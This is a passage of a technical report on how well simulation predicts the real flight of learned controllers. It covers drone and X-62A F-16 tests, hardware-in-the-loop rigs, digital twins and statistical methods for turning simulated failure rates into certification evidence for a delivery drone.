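The drone built by Cao and colleagues carries a weight on a cable, and it is difficult to simulate because the cable can go slack. The drone and the weight pull on each other while the cable is taut, but when it goes slack, the weight falls freely until the cable tightens again. The network that controls the drone trained for 25 minutes on a graphics processor, covering about 47 days of simulated flight. Without further training, it then flew a real 315 g drone with a 35 g weight through loops.

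A single loop took 0.98 seconds in simulation and 1.34 in reality, while a double loop took 2.87 and 3.14 seconds. Cao and colleagues call the differences slight and take the smaller relative difference on the double loop as a sign of consistency over longer flights. But the single loop took 37 per cent longer than predicted, and a fixed delay of about 0.3 seconds in each flight would also make the relative difference smaller on the longer one. The top speeds matched to within 6 per cent. The drone managed the manoeuvre, but the simulator predicted its timing poorly.

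The case closest in size to the delivery drone is an eight-rotor aircraft of about 10 kg. Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas (2024), in *Quantifying the Sim-To-Real Gap in UAV Disturbance Rejection*, trained a network to help such a drone hold its course in wind. A conventional autopilot flew the drone, and twice a second the network adjusted the requested horizontal speed by up to 1 m/s in each direction. During training, they varied the wind and flight direction and added noise to the sensor readings.

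The team made five real flights, four along a short path shaped like an E and one along a longer path. They estimated the wind by letting the drone drift, then repeated the flights in simulation with that wind and added turbulence:

| Measure | Short path, simulated | Short path, real | Long path, simulated | Long path, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the path | 0.49 m | 1.18 m | 0.54 m | 1.29 m |
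| Largest distance from the path | 2.00 m | 4.62 m | 2.04 m | 4.99 m |
| Time more than 2 m from the path | 0% | 15.9% | 0.2% | 20.7% |

The real drone strayed about 2.4 times as far as the simulated one. Coursey and colleagues attribute this mainly to a difference in heading. The simulated drone always faced north, but the real autopilot turned the drone towards each waypoint, and the measurements differed most from the simulation when the drone flew south. This explanation is plausible, but the team did not test it by repeating the flights with a fixed heading. The real drone was also a different model with different autopilot software. The team made no comparison flights without the network, so the results do not show whether the network helped in real wind.

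The domain randomisation varied wind but not heading, because the team assumed they could keep the heading fixed on the real drone. The maker of the delivery drone could easily make a similar mistake with an autopilot setting that nobody thinks of as part of the physics.

Coursey and colleagues consider the result adequate for many uses, since the drone stayed within 5 m of the path. However, its largest error was within about a centimetre of that limit, and the limit in simulation was only 2 m. An error of 5 m could put a drone on the neighbour's driveway when it was meant to land in a suburban garden. An authority would want the maker to set the limit before the flights.

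### Learned agents in an F-16

The largest aircraft in these tests is the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force modified to imitate the handling of other aircraft. Software agents trained in simulation first flew it in December 2022, under Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme run by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) describes agents from four developers flying against simulated opponents with simulated weapons. The programme manager reported no major issues but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", without giving figures.

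Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, an account by one of the developers, describes how test pilots found that the agent closed in too aggressively for a gunshot. They suggested a rule of thumb that limits closing speed according to the distance from the target. Engineers added it as a constraint in training, and the company says that precision and safety improved immediately. The reward in simulation had evidently left out something that pilots take for granted, and more accurate aerodynamics would not have fixed that.

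The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, according to Kohler (2024), *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. TWZ's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* reports that engineers reprogrammed the agents almost daily during three periods of testing. They could switch between agents on board in minutes, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), and sometimes uploaded new software in flight, according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024).

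In September 2023 the X-62A flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots on board could disengage the agent at any time, but Kohler says they never had to during the dogfights. The agents also worked within what TWZ calls "safety trips", software limits meant to prevent collisions and keep the aircraft within its permitted range of flight. Together, the pilots and these limits provided runtime assurance. The delivery drone has no pilot on board, so its maker would need an equally dependable automatic backup.

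Officials declined to say how often the agent won, and told Defense News that the purpose was to show that such agents can be tested safely. The flights support that claim, but they could not establish a failure rate. Even 21 flights with identical software and no intervention would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that pilots would have to intervene in fewer than about 13 per cent of flights. The software changed almost daily, so most versions probably flew only once or twice. According to TWZ's report, the commandant of the test pilot school said that neither civil nor military authorities yet had a way to certify learned agents that control critical parts of an aircraft.

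### Military flights up to late 2026

The early X-62A tests also avoided much of the sensing problem. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), written by a test pilot, notes that the aircraft did not yet use real sensors or face uncooperative opponents.

In February 2026 Lockheed Martin announced tests of an agent that evades missiles. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) reports that the agent trained on billions of simulated missions within hours, and that student test pilots then flew it through more than 100 test points. Engineers used the flights to correct the simulation and sent revised software to the aircraft within hours. The company also tested monitoring software that measures how closely an agent's behaviour in flight matches its behaviour in simulation. Such a monitor would be useful on a delivery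 drone, because it could detect a mismatch before it causes an accident. Lockheed Martin described the transfer from simulation to flight as robust but published no measurements of the gap between the two.

In April, an agent used live data from an infrared sensor to steer the X-62A towards other aircraft, and completed 27 intercepts in eight flights (D'Urso, 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*). In a parallel series of tests, the aircraft carried an agent from an outside developer and had stricter software rules to keep agents within set limits (Kohler, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*).

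In July, DARPA (2026) announced that an agent was also flying a standard F-16 fitted with an autonomy kit, which leaves the jet's core software unchanged. The pilot can switch between human and AI control, and DARPA plans to use a group of these aircraft to test several agents together. InternetUA's *Американський винищувач із ШІ готують до нових випробувань* (2026) reported in October that the Air Force had received more than 30 proposals for X-62A test flights in the 2027 and 2028 fiscal years, although it had planned to choose only three.

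Many other air-combat agents have flown only in simulation. In *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents*, Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama (2026) trained agents to fly pairs of simulated F-16s, and Brazilian fighter pilots recognised the teamwork from their own training. The simulated aircraft stayed at a constant altitude, and the researchers acknowledge that they have not compared the aircraft's behaviour with real flight data. The pilots' recognition is therefore evidence about the agents' tactics, but not about whether the agents could fly a real jet.

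The American agents have passed that test, but always with a pilot on board who can take over. The Air Force can therefore continue without knowing how often an agent would crash the aircraft on its own, whereas the maker of the delivery drone has to establish that rate.

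## Hardware-in-the-loop rigs and digital twins

Engineers have two main tools for making a simulator match the real aircraft more closely. A hardware-in-the-loop rig replaces the model of a part with the part itself. Instead of assuming that the landing networks always finish within 100 milliseconds, for example, the maker can connect the drone's own computer to the simulator and run them on it. A digital twin keeps the model but corrects it with data from the real aircraft. Flight records from a two-year-old drone, for example, can show how much weaker the simulated motors should be than new ones. Neither tool does much to correct errors in the simulated camera images, such as unrealistic wet grass.

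### One cycle of a rig

On a rig for the delivery drone, the flight computer sits on a bench running its usual software, while another computer simulates everything around it. Suppose the simulated drone is 4 m above a lawn and descending at 1.5 m/s. The rig repeats this cycle about a thousand times a second:

1. The simulation computer holds the drone's current state, meaning its position, speed, tilt, rate of rotation and rotor speeds.
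2. It calculates what each sensor would read in that state, adds noise, and sends the readings to the flight computer in the format of the real sensors. About 30 times a second it also renders a camera image.
3. The real flight computer runs the autopilot and the landing networks on these inputs and works out a command for each motor.
4. The rig picks up the commands at the connectors where the motor controllers would normally be.
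5. The simulation computer turns the commands into rotor speeds and forces, moves the drone down by 1.5 mm, and starts again from the new state.

If the simulation computer takes more than a millisecond per cycle, the simulated physics falls behind the flight computer's clock, as happened in CrazySim.

Hardware-in-the-loop rigs differ in how much of the drone is real hardware. *A Step-by-Step Guide to Creating a Robust Autonomous Drone Testing Pipeline* (Jiang, Deng et al., 2025) describes a common arrangement in which the open-source autopilot PX4 runs on a real flight controller and a second computer handles perception and planning. *RflyUT-Sim* (Li, Tao et al., 2025) connects a real flight controller by USB to a simulation of about 100 virtual drones to test it in traffic. The platform can also inject motor failures, broken propellers and lost messages.

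A hardware-in-the-loop rig still simulates the air, the light and the drone's structure. The rig does not shake, so vibration reaches the flight software only if someone has modelled it, and gusts are only as realistic as the wind model. If the landing network misjudges rendered shadows on an ordinary computer, it will probably misjudge them on the real flight computer too.

### What the real computer changes

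Timing is the most obvious difference between software tests and flight hardware. A landing network may have a powerful processor to itself on a desktop, but on the drone it shares processing time with the autopilot, radio and cameras. *LNN-Fly* (2026) describes a learned controller that uses lidar to avoid obstacles. In real flight, the controller's typical processing time was well below the time available, but occasional scheduling and communication delays made some steps take much longer. At 30 steps a second, a delay that occurs once in 10,000 steps would occur about every five and a half minutes.

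Numerical differences are easier to miss. Engineers often convert a network to numbers with fewer digits so that it runs fast enough on a small computer. In the common 16-bit format, neighbouring values between 0.5 and 1 are about 0.0005 apart. If the landing network scores one spot at 0.8124 and another at 0.8126, both become 0.8125, and the drone may choose a different spot than it did in the software test. Jiang and colleagues found that converting a network for the onboard computer slightly reduced its accuracy, so they had to adjust it afterwards. Any landings simulated before that adjustment were evidence about a slightly different network.

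A rig also tests the connections between parts. Suppose an altimeter sends its readings in centimetres and the flight software reads them as millimetres. A rig that reproduces the altimeter's messages can reveal the mistake, which a software test would miss if it passed the true height directly to the autopilot. *Event-Driven Simulation for Rapid Iterative Development of Distributed Space Flight Software* (2025) lists defects that hardware tests often catch and simulation misses, including problems with memory use, running time, networking and process scheduling. It adds that small teams often lack the hardware.

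The rig can introduce delays. An uncompressed colour image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels takes about 25 milliseconds to cross a gigabit network cable, and the real drone has no such cable between camera and computer. *Aero-VPA* (2026) specifies a rig for a learned flight controller. The rig accounts for this delay by synchronising the clocks of both computers, measuring the image transfer separately, and reporting the total delay with and without it. The specification also fixes the onboard computer's power setting and records its temperature, because a processor may slow down when hot. An authority would want these details, since a test on a cool bench may not represent a drone that has been flying in hot weather.

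### Faults that software runs missed

The closest published case to the delivery drone is a landing system from Macquarie University in Sydney. Schroder, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Autonomous Landing Systems*, trained a neural network on simulated images to find a printed marker on the ground. A conventional program then planned a path down to the marker around any obstacles. The team tested the system first on a desktop computer and then with the landing software on a Jetson Nano, the small computer the drone carries. These are the results of 150 simulated landings in each set-up:

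| Outcome | Desktop computer only | Real onboard computer |
|---|---|---|
| Successful landing | 84% | 72% |
| Collision | 3.3% | 14% |
| Poor landing | 12.7% | 6% |

Collisions rose from 5 to 21 because the onboard computer was too slow. All four of its processor cores were heavily loaded, and when the drone met a new obstacle, the new path sometimes arrived too late. The planning method was the same in both set-ups, so more desktop runs would not have revealed the problem.

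The percentages for the onboard computer add up to only 92, which leaves 12 landings unaccounted for. If all 12 succeeded, the success rate would be 80 per cent and the overall drop would be small, but the rise in collisions would remain. The rig's hardware is also in some doubt, because Schroder and colleagues ran the autopilot software on the simulation computer, whereas Jiang and colleagues, describing the same landing system, include a real flight controller.

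Real flights then exposed problems that the rig had missed. The drone landed 60 cm from the marker on average, compared with 25 cm in both kinds of simulation, mainly because of wind and errors in satellite positioning. The onboard computer also used noticeably more memory and processing power than on the rig, because it had to handle live camera feeds. The rig therefore understated the load that caused the extra collisions. The real flights took place in simpler surroundings, so they can't show how many more collisions the higher load would have caused.

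In *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026) trained a network to point a small satellite's sensor at a target while keeping it away from the Sun. They ran thousands of software simulations, plus ten tests with the spacecraft's processor and eight that also included its attitude control hardware. The ten processor tests revealed that the network sent new commands before the satellite had settled after the previous ones, and that the software miscalculated some pointing commands.

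Hobbs and colleagues stress that the processor must run in a closed loop with the simulator, because recorded data can't respond to its decisions. In orbit, the satellite's behaviour closely matched both the simulations and the hardware runs. The team made those comparisons after the flight, using the satellite's actual starting state, so they test the models but not the ability to forecast a flight in advance. The satellite also faced no gusts or ground effect, and its network did not use camera images.

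Faults found in simulation can also be false. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) reports that field tests of small drones reproduced four of six faults found in simulation. The other two came from differences in how the simulator handled the drone's permitted area and its emergency behaviour.

A rig runs in real time, so it can't replace the large software campaign. At 30 seconds each, 90 million landings would take one rig about 86 years. But it could repeat 10,000 of them in three and a half days, and the maker could compare each one with the software run of the same scenario. If the landings that fail on the rig differ from those that fail in software, the software campaign has left out something that affects the outcome.

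### A real drone in a virtual garden

Some rigs let the whole drone fly. *E2E-Fly* describes one in which a small quadrotor flies in an empty hall while cameras on the walls track its position. A program places a virtual drone at the same position in a virtual scene and renders what its camera would see, 30 times a second. The network steers by these images, so the real drone swerves around virtual trees. The motors, battery, vibration and air resistance are real, but hitting a virtual tree does no damage. If the drone strays too far, a conventional controller takes over and holds it in a hover.

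This would suit the delivery drone's landings, which are slow and need little room. The maker could have a virtual toddler run under a real drone hundreds of times and check whether the drone stops its descent in time. Unlike a bench test, this would show how well the motors brake the drone in flight, and it wouldn't need a physical dummy.

The hall still doesn't reproduce every condition of real flight. The drone's real camera isn't used, and wall cameras give a far more accurate position than satellites would. A virtual hedge doesn't shelter the drone from wind or deflect the air from its rotors. If the virtual landing spot is a terrace half a metre above the real floor, the ground effect will be too weak. The computing may also be done on the ground instead of on board, which adds delay. In *E2E-Fly*, sending data to a ground computer and back took about 90 milliseconds, compared with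 less than 30 when the drone carried its own computer. A drone descending at 3 m/s drops about 18 cm in the extra time.

### How a digital twin learns

Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, give the usual definition of a digital twin: a virtual representation of a physical system that can make predictions and be updated with data from the real system. To update an aircraft's twin, a program compares the twin's prediction of what the aircraft will do in a given flight with the telemetry, the measurements that the aircraft records or transmits. The program then re-estimates the twin's parameters to reduce the difference. If the difference is larger than chance would explain, the program alerts an engineer.

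Suppose one of the delivery drone's motors has a worn bearing. The best time to look for it is the flight home, when there is no parcel to change the weight. The twin predicts that each motor needs a command of 60 per cent to hold a hover, but telemetry shows that the rear left one needs 63 per cent. If thrust grows with the square of the command, the motor's effectiveness compared with a new one is

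(0.60 / 0.63)² = 0.907

so it produces about 9 per cent less thrust for the same command. If all four commands had risen together, a weak battery or thin air would be a likelier explanation.

One flight is not enough to trust this figure, because a steady breeze could have had a similar effect. A standard method, the Kalman filter, therefore moves the estimate only part of the way:

new estimate = old estimate + K · (measured value − old estimate)

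K = u² / (u² + e²)

Here u is the uncertainty of the old estimate and e is that of the measurement. If the twin starts with an effectiveness of 1.00 ± 0.02 and the measurement from one flight has an uncertainty of ± 0.04, then K = 0.0004 / (0.0004 + 0.0016) = 0.2. The new estimate is 1.00 − 0.2 × 0.093, or about 0.98. Each further flight with the same reading brings the estimate closer to the measurement, to 0.95 after five flights and 0.93 after ten. Since K shrinks as the estimate becomes more certain, engineers usually add a little uncertainty before each flight so that new wear still changes the estimate.

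The first reading differs from the prediction by about twice the expected scatter, which could be chance. After five such flights the average difference is about 3.5 times the expected scatter, and the program should raise an alarm. But as the twin adjusts to the weak motor, its predictions match the telemetry again, and an alarm based only on prediction errors stops even though the bearing is no better. The maker therefore also needs a fixed limit on the parameter itself, such as grounding any drone with a motor below 0.90.

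With the updated estimate, the maker can simulate this drone's landings again to check whether it can still stop in time with a heavy parcel. But a type certificate covers the design rather than a single worn drone. A hundred twins are more useful for certification than one because they show how much motors vary across a fleet. The maker could then draw motor strengths from that measured spread in its simulation campaign instead of guessing a range.

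### Models that are twins in name only

Many simulators are called digital twins even though nobody updates them to match the physical system. Hobbs and colleagues use "digital twin" for a simulation that represents more of the spacecraft's subsystems in greater detail. The digital twin of the AERPAW radio testbed is a software copy in which researchers rehearse experiments. Both are useful, but a detailed model that nobody updates describes the aircraft as it was when it was measured, and becomes less accurate as the aircraft ages.

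To check whether a model is a digital twin, a buyer or an authority can ask when data from the real aircraft last changed it, and which parameter changed. Some twins update only part of what they represent. For example, if a program moves a virtual drone to the real drone's latest position but still models the motors as new, its predictions for the next ten seconds will be no better than before.

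### The UK airspace twin

One of the best-documented digital twins in aviation models a region of airspace and its traffic instead of a single aircraft. Pepper, Keane and colleagues (2026) built it to train and test AI agents for air traffic control, and describe it in *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace*. NATS, which controls Britain's en route traffic, worked on it with the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. The twin covers 32 sectors of airspace above 19,500 feet and draws on records of more than 20 million flights. A user can have an agent control one sector while aircraft in the surrounding airspace follow their recorded or live tracks.

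The twin has to predict how aircraft in that sector respond to instructions. It starts from a standard performance model for each aircraft type and adds learned corrections for speed, thrust and drag. Because controllers don't know an aircraft's exact weight or how its pilots will fly a descent, the twin draws these corrections at random from a distribution fitted to past flights.

Keane and colleagues organise the evidence for the twin as an assurance case, a structured argument that links evidence to an overall claim, in this case that the twin is accurate and faithful enough for its intended uses. They compare the stored data with the real airspace, the replayed flights with the stored data, and the predicted flights with the replayed ones, then turn to the agents and their connection to the twin. Eleven narrower claims cover these stages, and the team records the assumptions behind each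 piece of evidence. This breakdown can show whether an error in an aircraft's predicted position came from the radar data, the replay or the prediction.

The argument is unfinished, and Keane and colleagues do not yet claim that the twin is assured. They also set no pass mark for some of the evidence, including a comparison of how long real and simulated Boeing 737-800s took to reach the bottom of their descent. The largest gap between the two cumulative distributions was 16 percentage points, so when half the real aircraft had levelled off, the simulated share could have been anywhere from 34 to 66 per cent.

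When the twin was used to make a single best prediction, Pepper and colleagues found an average error in descent rate of 566 feet per minute, compared with 1,009 for the standard model. However, the test used a week of traffic from July 2019, and Keane and colleagues give July to September 2019 as the training period. Unless the team kept the test flights out of the training data, the twin may be less accurate on other dates.

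The error thresholds come from a separate test. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, put agents through exercises from the course that NATS gives to trainee controllers. The exercises contain carefully designed conflicts between aircraft, so the twin must not move an aircraft far enough to create or remove one. Instructors suggested limits of 2.5 nautical miles horizontally and 500 feet vertically, half the distances that controllers must keep between aircraft. The team replayed trainees' instructions in the twin and compared the resulting flight paths with those from the college's simulator:

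| Exercise | Runs | Aircraft outside the limits | Average horizontal error | Average vertical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 0% | 0.25 nautical miles | 10 feet |
| 2 | 16 | 2.1% | 0.26 nautical miles | 32 feet |
| 3 | 12 | 7.9% | 0.17 nautical miles | 37 feet |

The team manually checked the aircraft that were outside the limits to confirm that they did not alter the conflicts. The third exercise had the smallest average horizontal error but the most aircraft outside the limits, which is a good reason to report both measures.

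The limits are a judgement, and meeting them does not guarantee that the twin reproduces the separation between aircraft. Two aircraft that are 5 nautical miles apart in the college's simulator could each be off by 2.4 miles towards the other in the twin, leaving them 0.2 miles apart, and both would still pass. The average errors suggest that this is unlikely. A more important limitation is that the comparison is between two simulators, so it shows that the twin reproduces the college's exercises but not that it reproduces real traffic.

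Hawk follows rules taken from expert controllers, and Falcon searches for the best set of flight paths, so the agents in these trials were not learned functions either. After revisions, Hawk received a satisfactory grade in three of four areas in August 2025 but still failed on safety. Instructors marked agents down for instructions that would keep aircraft apart only if nothing went wrong, even when no two aircraft came too close. A test of the delivery drone could likewise record how much margin each landing had, as well as whether it failed.

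### What normal flights cannot teach

A digital twin has the most data on the conditions in which the real system usually operates. The UK team removes emergency, military and police flights from its data, and has to set up radio failures and cabin decompressions by hand. The twin also does not yet use live radar tracks to adjust its predictions to individual aircraft, so it predicts typical behaviour for the aircraft's type even when an aircraft is climbing unusually slowly.

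The delivery drone's twin would have the same weakness. Thousands of flights home would provide precise data on how its motors behave at commands near 60 per cent, but little evidence about full power, which the drone needs in an emergency, and almost none about flight on three rotors. A worn bearing may reduce thrust by 9 per cent for months and then seize. The twin's uncertainty would meanwhile keep shrinking, because the formula treats every uneventful flight as information about one number and does not test whether that number still describes the motor at full power.

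The maker can fill some of these gaps, for instance by running each motor briefly at full power during maintenance. It can also record the range of speeds, tilts and commands in the twin's data and flag any simulated flight outside that range. Keane and colleagues propose a similar check for their twin, which would warn an agent when traffic falls outside the conditions in which the twin's predictions can be trusted.

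### Which version produced the evidence

Updating a model makes it more accurate but can undermine evidence already collected with it. Suppose the maker simulates 90 million landings in January, when the average motor in the twins has 0.99 of its original strength. By June the figure is 0.95. The January result still holds for the January model, but the authority wants evidence about the drones flying now, and some landings that succeeded in January might fail if simulated again in June.

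Keane and colleagues keep their virtual environment under version control, storing every release along with the software it depends on. They also make a separate claim for each language model that generates test scenarios, because evidence about one model does not carry over to another. Updating from live data is harder to handle because the model has already changed by the time anyone has checked a prediction against what happened, so the check always applies to an earlier version. According to Keane and colleagues, EASA's guidance and the FAA's AI roadmap both describe this kind of learning as incompatible with current certification.

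One practical solution is for the maker to keep two copies of the twin. One keeps learning and helps the maker decide when to replace a motor. The maker freezes the other for the certification campaign and stores it with everything else that could affect the result: the landing networks in the form that runs on the drone, the flight software, the scenarios, the random seeds and the rig settings. When the learning copy differs from the frozen one by more than a limit agreed in advance, the maker freezes a new version and repeats a fixed set of difficult landings. If the outcomes change, the maker has to repeat the whole campaign.

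## Carrying a simulated failure rate over to real flight

If the delivery drone's maker simulates 90 million landings without a fatal one, the rule of three puts the failure rate in the simulator below one in 30 million, the limit at SAIL V. But the authority needs that figure for real landings. To connect the two rates, the maker has to fly some landings, simulate the same ones and compare the results.

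### What paired flights can prove

A landing that fails in flight either fails in simulation too or is safe there. The real failure rate is therefore the sum of two parts:

P(fails in flight) = P(fails in both) + P(safe in simulation, fails in flight)

The first part cannot be larger than the simulated failure rate, so

P(fails in flight) ≤ P(fails in simulation) + P(safe in simulation, fails in flight)

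The 90 million runs bring the first term on the right down to one in 30 million but provide no information about the second. To estimate the second term, the maker has to land the real drone, record the wind, the light and the people in the garden, and simulate the same landing. If n such pairs include no landing that was safe in simulation but failed in flight, the second term is at most about 3/n. With 30,000 pairs, that limit is one in 10,000, so the sum is still about one in 10,000, which the maker could have claimed from the 30,000 flights alone.

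This limit applies to any simulator that the authority judges only by which runs passed. It applies even to a perfect simulator, because 30,000 matching pairs are too few to reliably distinguish it from a simulator that misses one failure in every 20,000 landings.

Another approach is to assume a value for the mismatch. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023) derives bounds on the failure probability from simulation alone. The basic version assumes the simulator matches reality exactly, and an extended version allows for a stated amount of mismatch. The maker of the delivery drone would have to justify a mismatch of less than one landing in 30 million, which is as hard as proving the failure rate itself.

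### Control variates

Simulation can save many flights when the maker wants to know an average, such as how far from the target the drone usually lands. If the test flights happened to take place on windy days, simulations of those same flights will also show larger errors than the simulator's long-run average. The difference indicates how much to correct the real average. Statisticians call this the method of control variates:

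estimate = average of (F − β · G) over n pairs + β · average of G over k extra simulations

F is the result of a real flight, G is the result of a simulated one, and β is a weight. A constant bias in the simulator cancels out, because G is subtracted once and added once. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, show that with the best choice of β the variance of the estimate is

variance = (variance of F / n) · (1 − ρ² · k / (k + n))

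where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results. With many more simulations than flights, the last factor approaches 1 − ρ². At ρ = 0.9 it is 0.19, so the maker needs about five times fewer flights. If landing errors typically vary by 40 cm, for example, estimating their average with a standard error of 2 cm takes 400 flights without a simulator and 76 with one.

Luo and colleagues tested the method on the average distance between a self-driving car and the nearest vehicle at intersections. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.995, and 138 real drives, with their simulated copies and 781 further simulations, gave as precise an estimate as 807 real drives. For a four-legged robot, the correlation was only 0.07, and the variance of the estimate fell by less than 1 per cent. Training a model to predict the real result from the simulated one raised the correlation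 to 0.62, but it used up some of the pairs of real and simulated tests, so the variance fell by only 6 per cent. They equate this with 38 per cent more real tests. A 6 per cent lower variance is equivalent to only about 6 per cent more tests, and the 38 per cent figure appears to leave out the pairs used for training.

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar correction, with a guarantee that holds for small samples. The team tested robot arms on about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, using 60 paired trials at a time. The method saved more than 25 per cent of the real trials at a correlation of 0.72, more than 20 per cent at 0.59, and none at −0.05. Running up to 50,000 simulations did not narrow the interval beyond a limit set by the 60 pairs. The team also warns that control-variate intervals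 can be too narrow, because they rely on a variance estimated from few pairs. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses the same paired correction for robot arms, with simulated scenes built by Gaussian splatting.

When pairs are not available, Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *X4Val*, train a network to predict the real result from the scene, using data from other places or earlier software, and correct the network's bias with real tests. Data from the United States reduced the variance of an estimate for driving in Germany by 15 to 20 per cent. Data from five earlier versions of a driving network reduced the variance by 38.4 per cent for the sixth, although that experiment used a detailed simulation in place of real driving. After retraining its landing network, the maker of the delivery drone could use the old network's results in the same way.

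None of this helps much with rare failures. If F is 1 for a failure and 0 for a safe landing, a series of safe flights is all zeros, so there is no variance to reduce and no correlation to measure. Even if the maker knew that ρ was 0.9, the number of flights needed would fall only from 90 million to about 17 million.

### Using simulators to place bets

Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, found a way to use simulators that stays valid however bad they are. For each possible value m of the true average, an imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against m. Before each real trial, the simulators' predictions determine the stake λ. The real result y, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, then multiplies the wealth by

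1 + λ · (y − m)

If m is the true average, no betting strategy makes the wealth grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5 per cent. The method therefore rejects every m for which the wealth reaches 20, and the remaining values form a 95 per cent confidence interval. With a good simulator, the stakes are better and the method rejects wrong values sooner. A bad simulator makes the interval wider but doesn't reduce its 95 per cent coverage.

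An earlier version of the method, in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (Mahboob, Chen and Weng, 2026), produced a single estimate without an interval. In tests on synthetic data and three robots, the newer version's intervals were about 52 per cent narrower than those of rival methods, or 32 per cent narrower with 30 trials or fewer. For two of the three robots, however, the "simulators" were invented probability distributions with no physics. For the third, a humanoid, three physics simulations performed about the same overall as far larger sets of invented distributions. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from good guesses about the average and the scatter.

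Betting is also subject to the limit for rare failures. The largest permissible bet on a safe flight multiplies the wealth by 1/(1 − m) if it wins. After n safe flights the wealth is (1 − m)⁻ⁿ, which reaches 20 when m is about 3/n. So even with a simulator that correctly predicts every safe flight, betting gives no better bound than the rule of three.

### How small errors change a rare failure rate

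A simulator can predict typical landings well and still be badly wrong about the failure rate. Suppose the drone must not land more than 2 m too far towards the street, and its error in that direction follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The failure rate depends on how many standard deviations separate the average error from the limit:

| | Average error | Standard deviation | Distance to the limit | Failure rate |
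|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.5 m | 0.3 m | 5 standard deviations | 3 in 10 million |
| Simulation, average corrected | 0.6 m | 0.3 m | 4.7 standard deviations | 1.5 in a million |
| Real flight | 0.6 m | 0.4 m | 3.5 standard deviations | 2 in 10,000 |

The average and the standard deviation are each only 10 cm larger in flight, but the failure rate is about 800 times as high. Few simulators tested against real drones of this size have matched real flight that closely. In the tests by Coursey and colleagues, the 10 kg drone strayed 70 cm further from its path in flight than in simulation.

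In the middle row, the maker uses control variates to correct the average but not the scatter, and the estimated failure rate is still about 150 times too low.

### Getting past the limit with assumptions

The black-box limit comes from reducing each flight to pass or fail. If the maker also records how far each landing was from the limit, it can learn much more from the same flights. In the example above, only one real landing in about 4,300 breaks the limit, so 100 flights would probably all pass. Those 100 passes would show only that the failure rate is below about 3 per cent. But the 100 measured errors would give the average error to within about 4 cm and the standard deviation to within about 3 cm. If the maker fitted a normal distribution to those errors, it could claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about one in 900.

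That claim depends on the assumption that the bell curve still holds for errors far larger than any the maker has measured. If the network chose a spot in the road in one landing out of 200, the real failure rate would be more than 20 times the fitted rate, but there would still be a 61 per cent chance that none of the 100 flights included such a landing.

Continuous measurements also make it easier to compare simulators. Schuck and colleagues needed only five flights per path to distinguish four simulators by their position errors. Three of them would have had the same pass-or-fail result, because the simulated drone completed every path in all three.

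Some researchers turn measured errors into a safety margin. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) calculates a bound on the simulator's error that covers every state of the system at a stated confidence. If the bound on landing position were 30 cm, the maker could tighten the simulated limit from 2 m to 1.7 m, and any landing that passed would also be safe in flight. *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) adds the measured error to the simulator as uncertainty and tests the controller there. Its hardware demonstrations, on a robot testbed called the Robotarium and a four-legged robot, all succeeded. But extending a bound to unmeasured states requires an assumption about how quickly the error can change from one state to another, and it can change abruptly when a motor reaches its maximum power.

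Engineers can also open the black box and validate its parts separately. If weather records show that a violent gust hits one landing in 10,000, and the drone survives 10,000 such gusts in front of a fan wall, then

P(a gust causes a failure) ≤ 1/10,000 × 3/10,000 = 3 in 100 million

This is just within the limit of one in 30 million, after 10,000 flights instead of 90 million. But gusts alone use up almost the entire allowance, and the maker needs a similar argument for every other cause, such as reflections, ponds and worn motors. The total also leaves out any cause that nobody has thought of. The parts may interact too, as in the Macquarie landing system, whose planner worked on a desktop computer but ran too slowly on the drone's own. So the maker has to calculate how uncertainty in each part affects the whole landing, much as *Rotorcraft Flight Simulation to support Aircraft Certification*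 (Rylko, van 't Hoff and colleagues, 2023) proposes for helicopters.

The maker can also fly more often in conditions where the simulator's error varies most. Suppose 90 per cent of landings are on open lawns, where the difference between simulated and real position typically varies by 5 cm, and 10 per cent are behind walls, where it varies by 50 cm. If the maker divides 100 flights in those proportions, only ten are behind walls. If it instead makes 53 flights behind walls and 47 on lawns, and weights the results by how common each kind of landing is, it can estimate the simulator's average error as precisely as with about 300 flights divided in proportion. Badithela and colleagues leave this kind of sampling to future work. Its weakness is that a simulator may be wrong in conditions where nobody doubts it, and those conditions get the fewest flights.

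### Beliefs about a new place and flights by an old network

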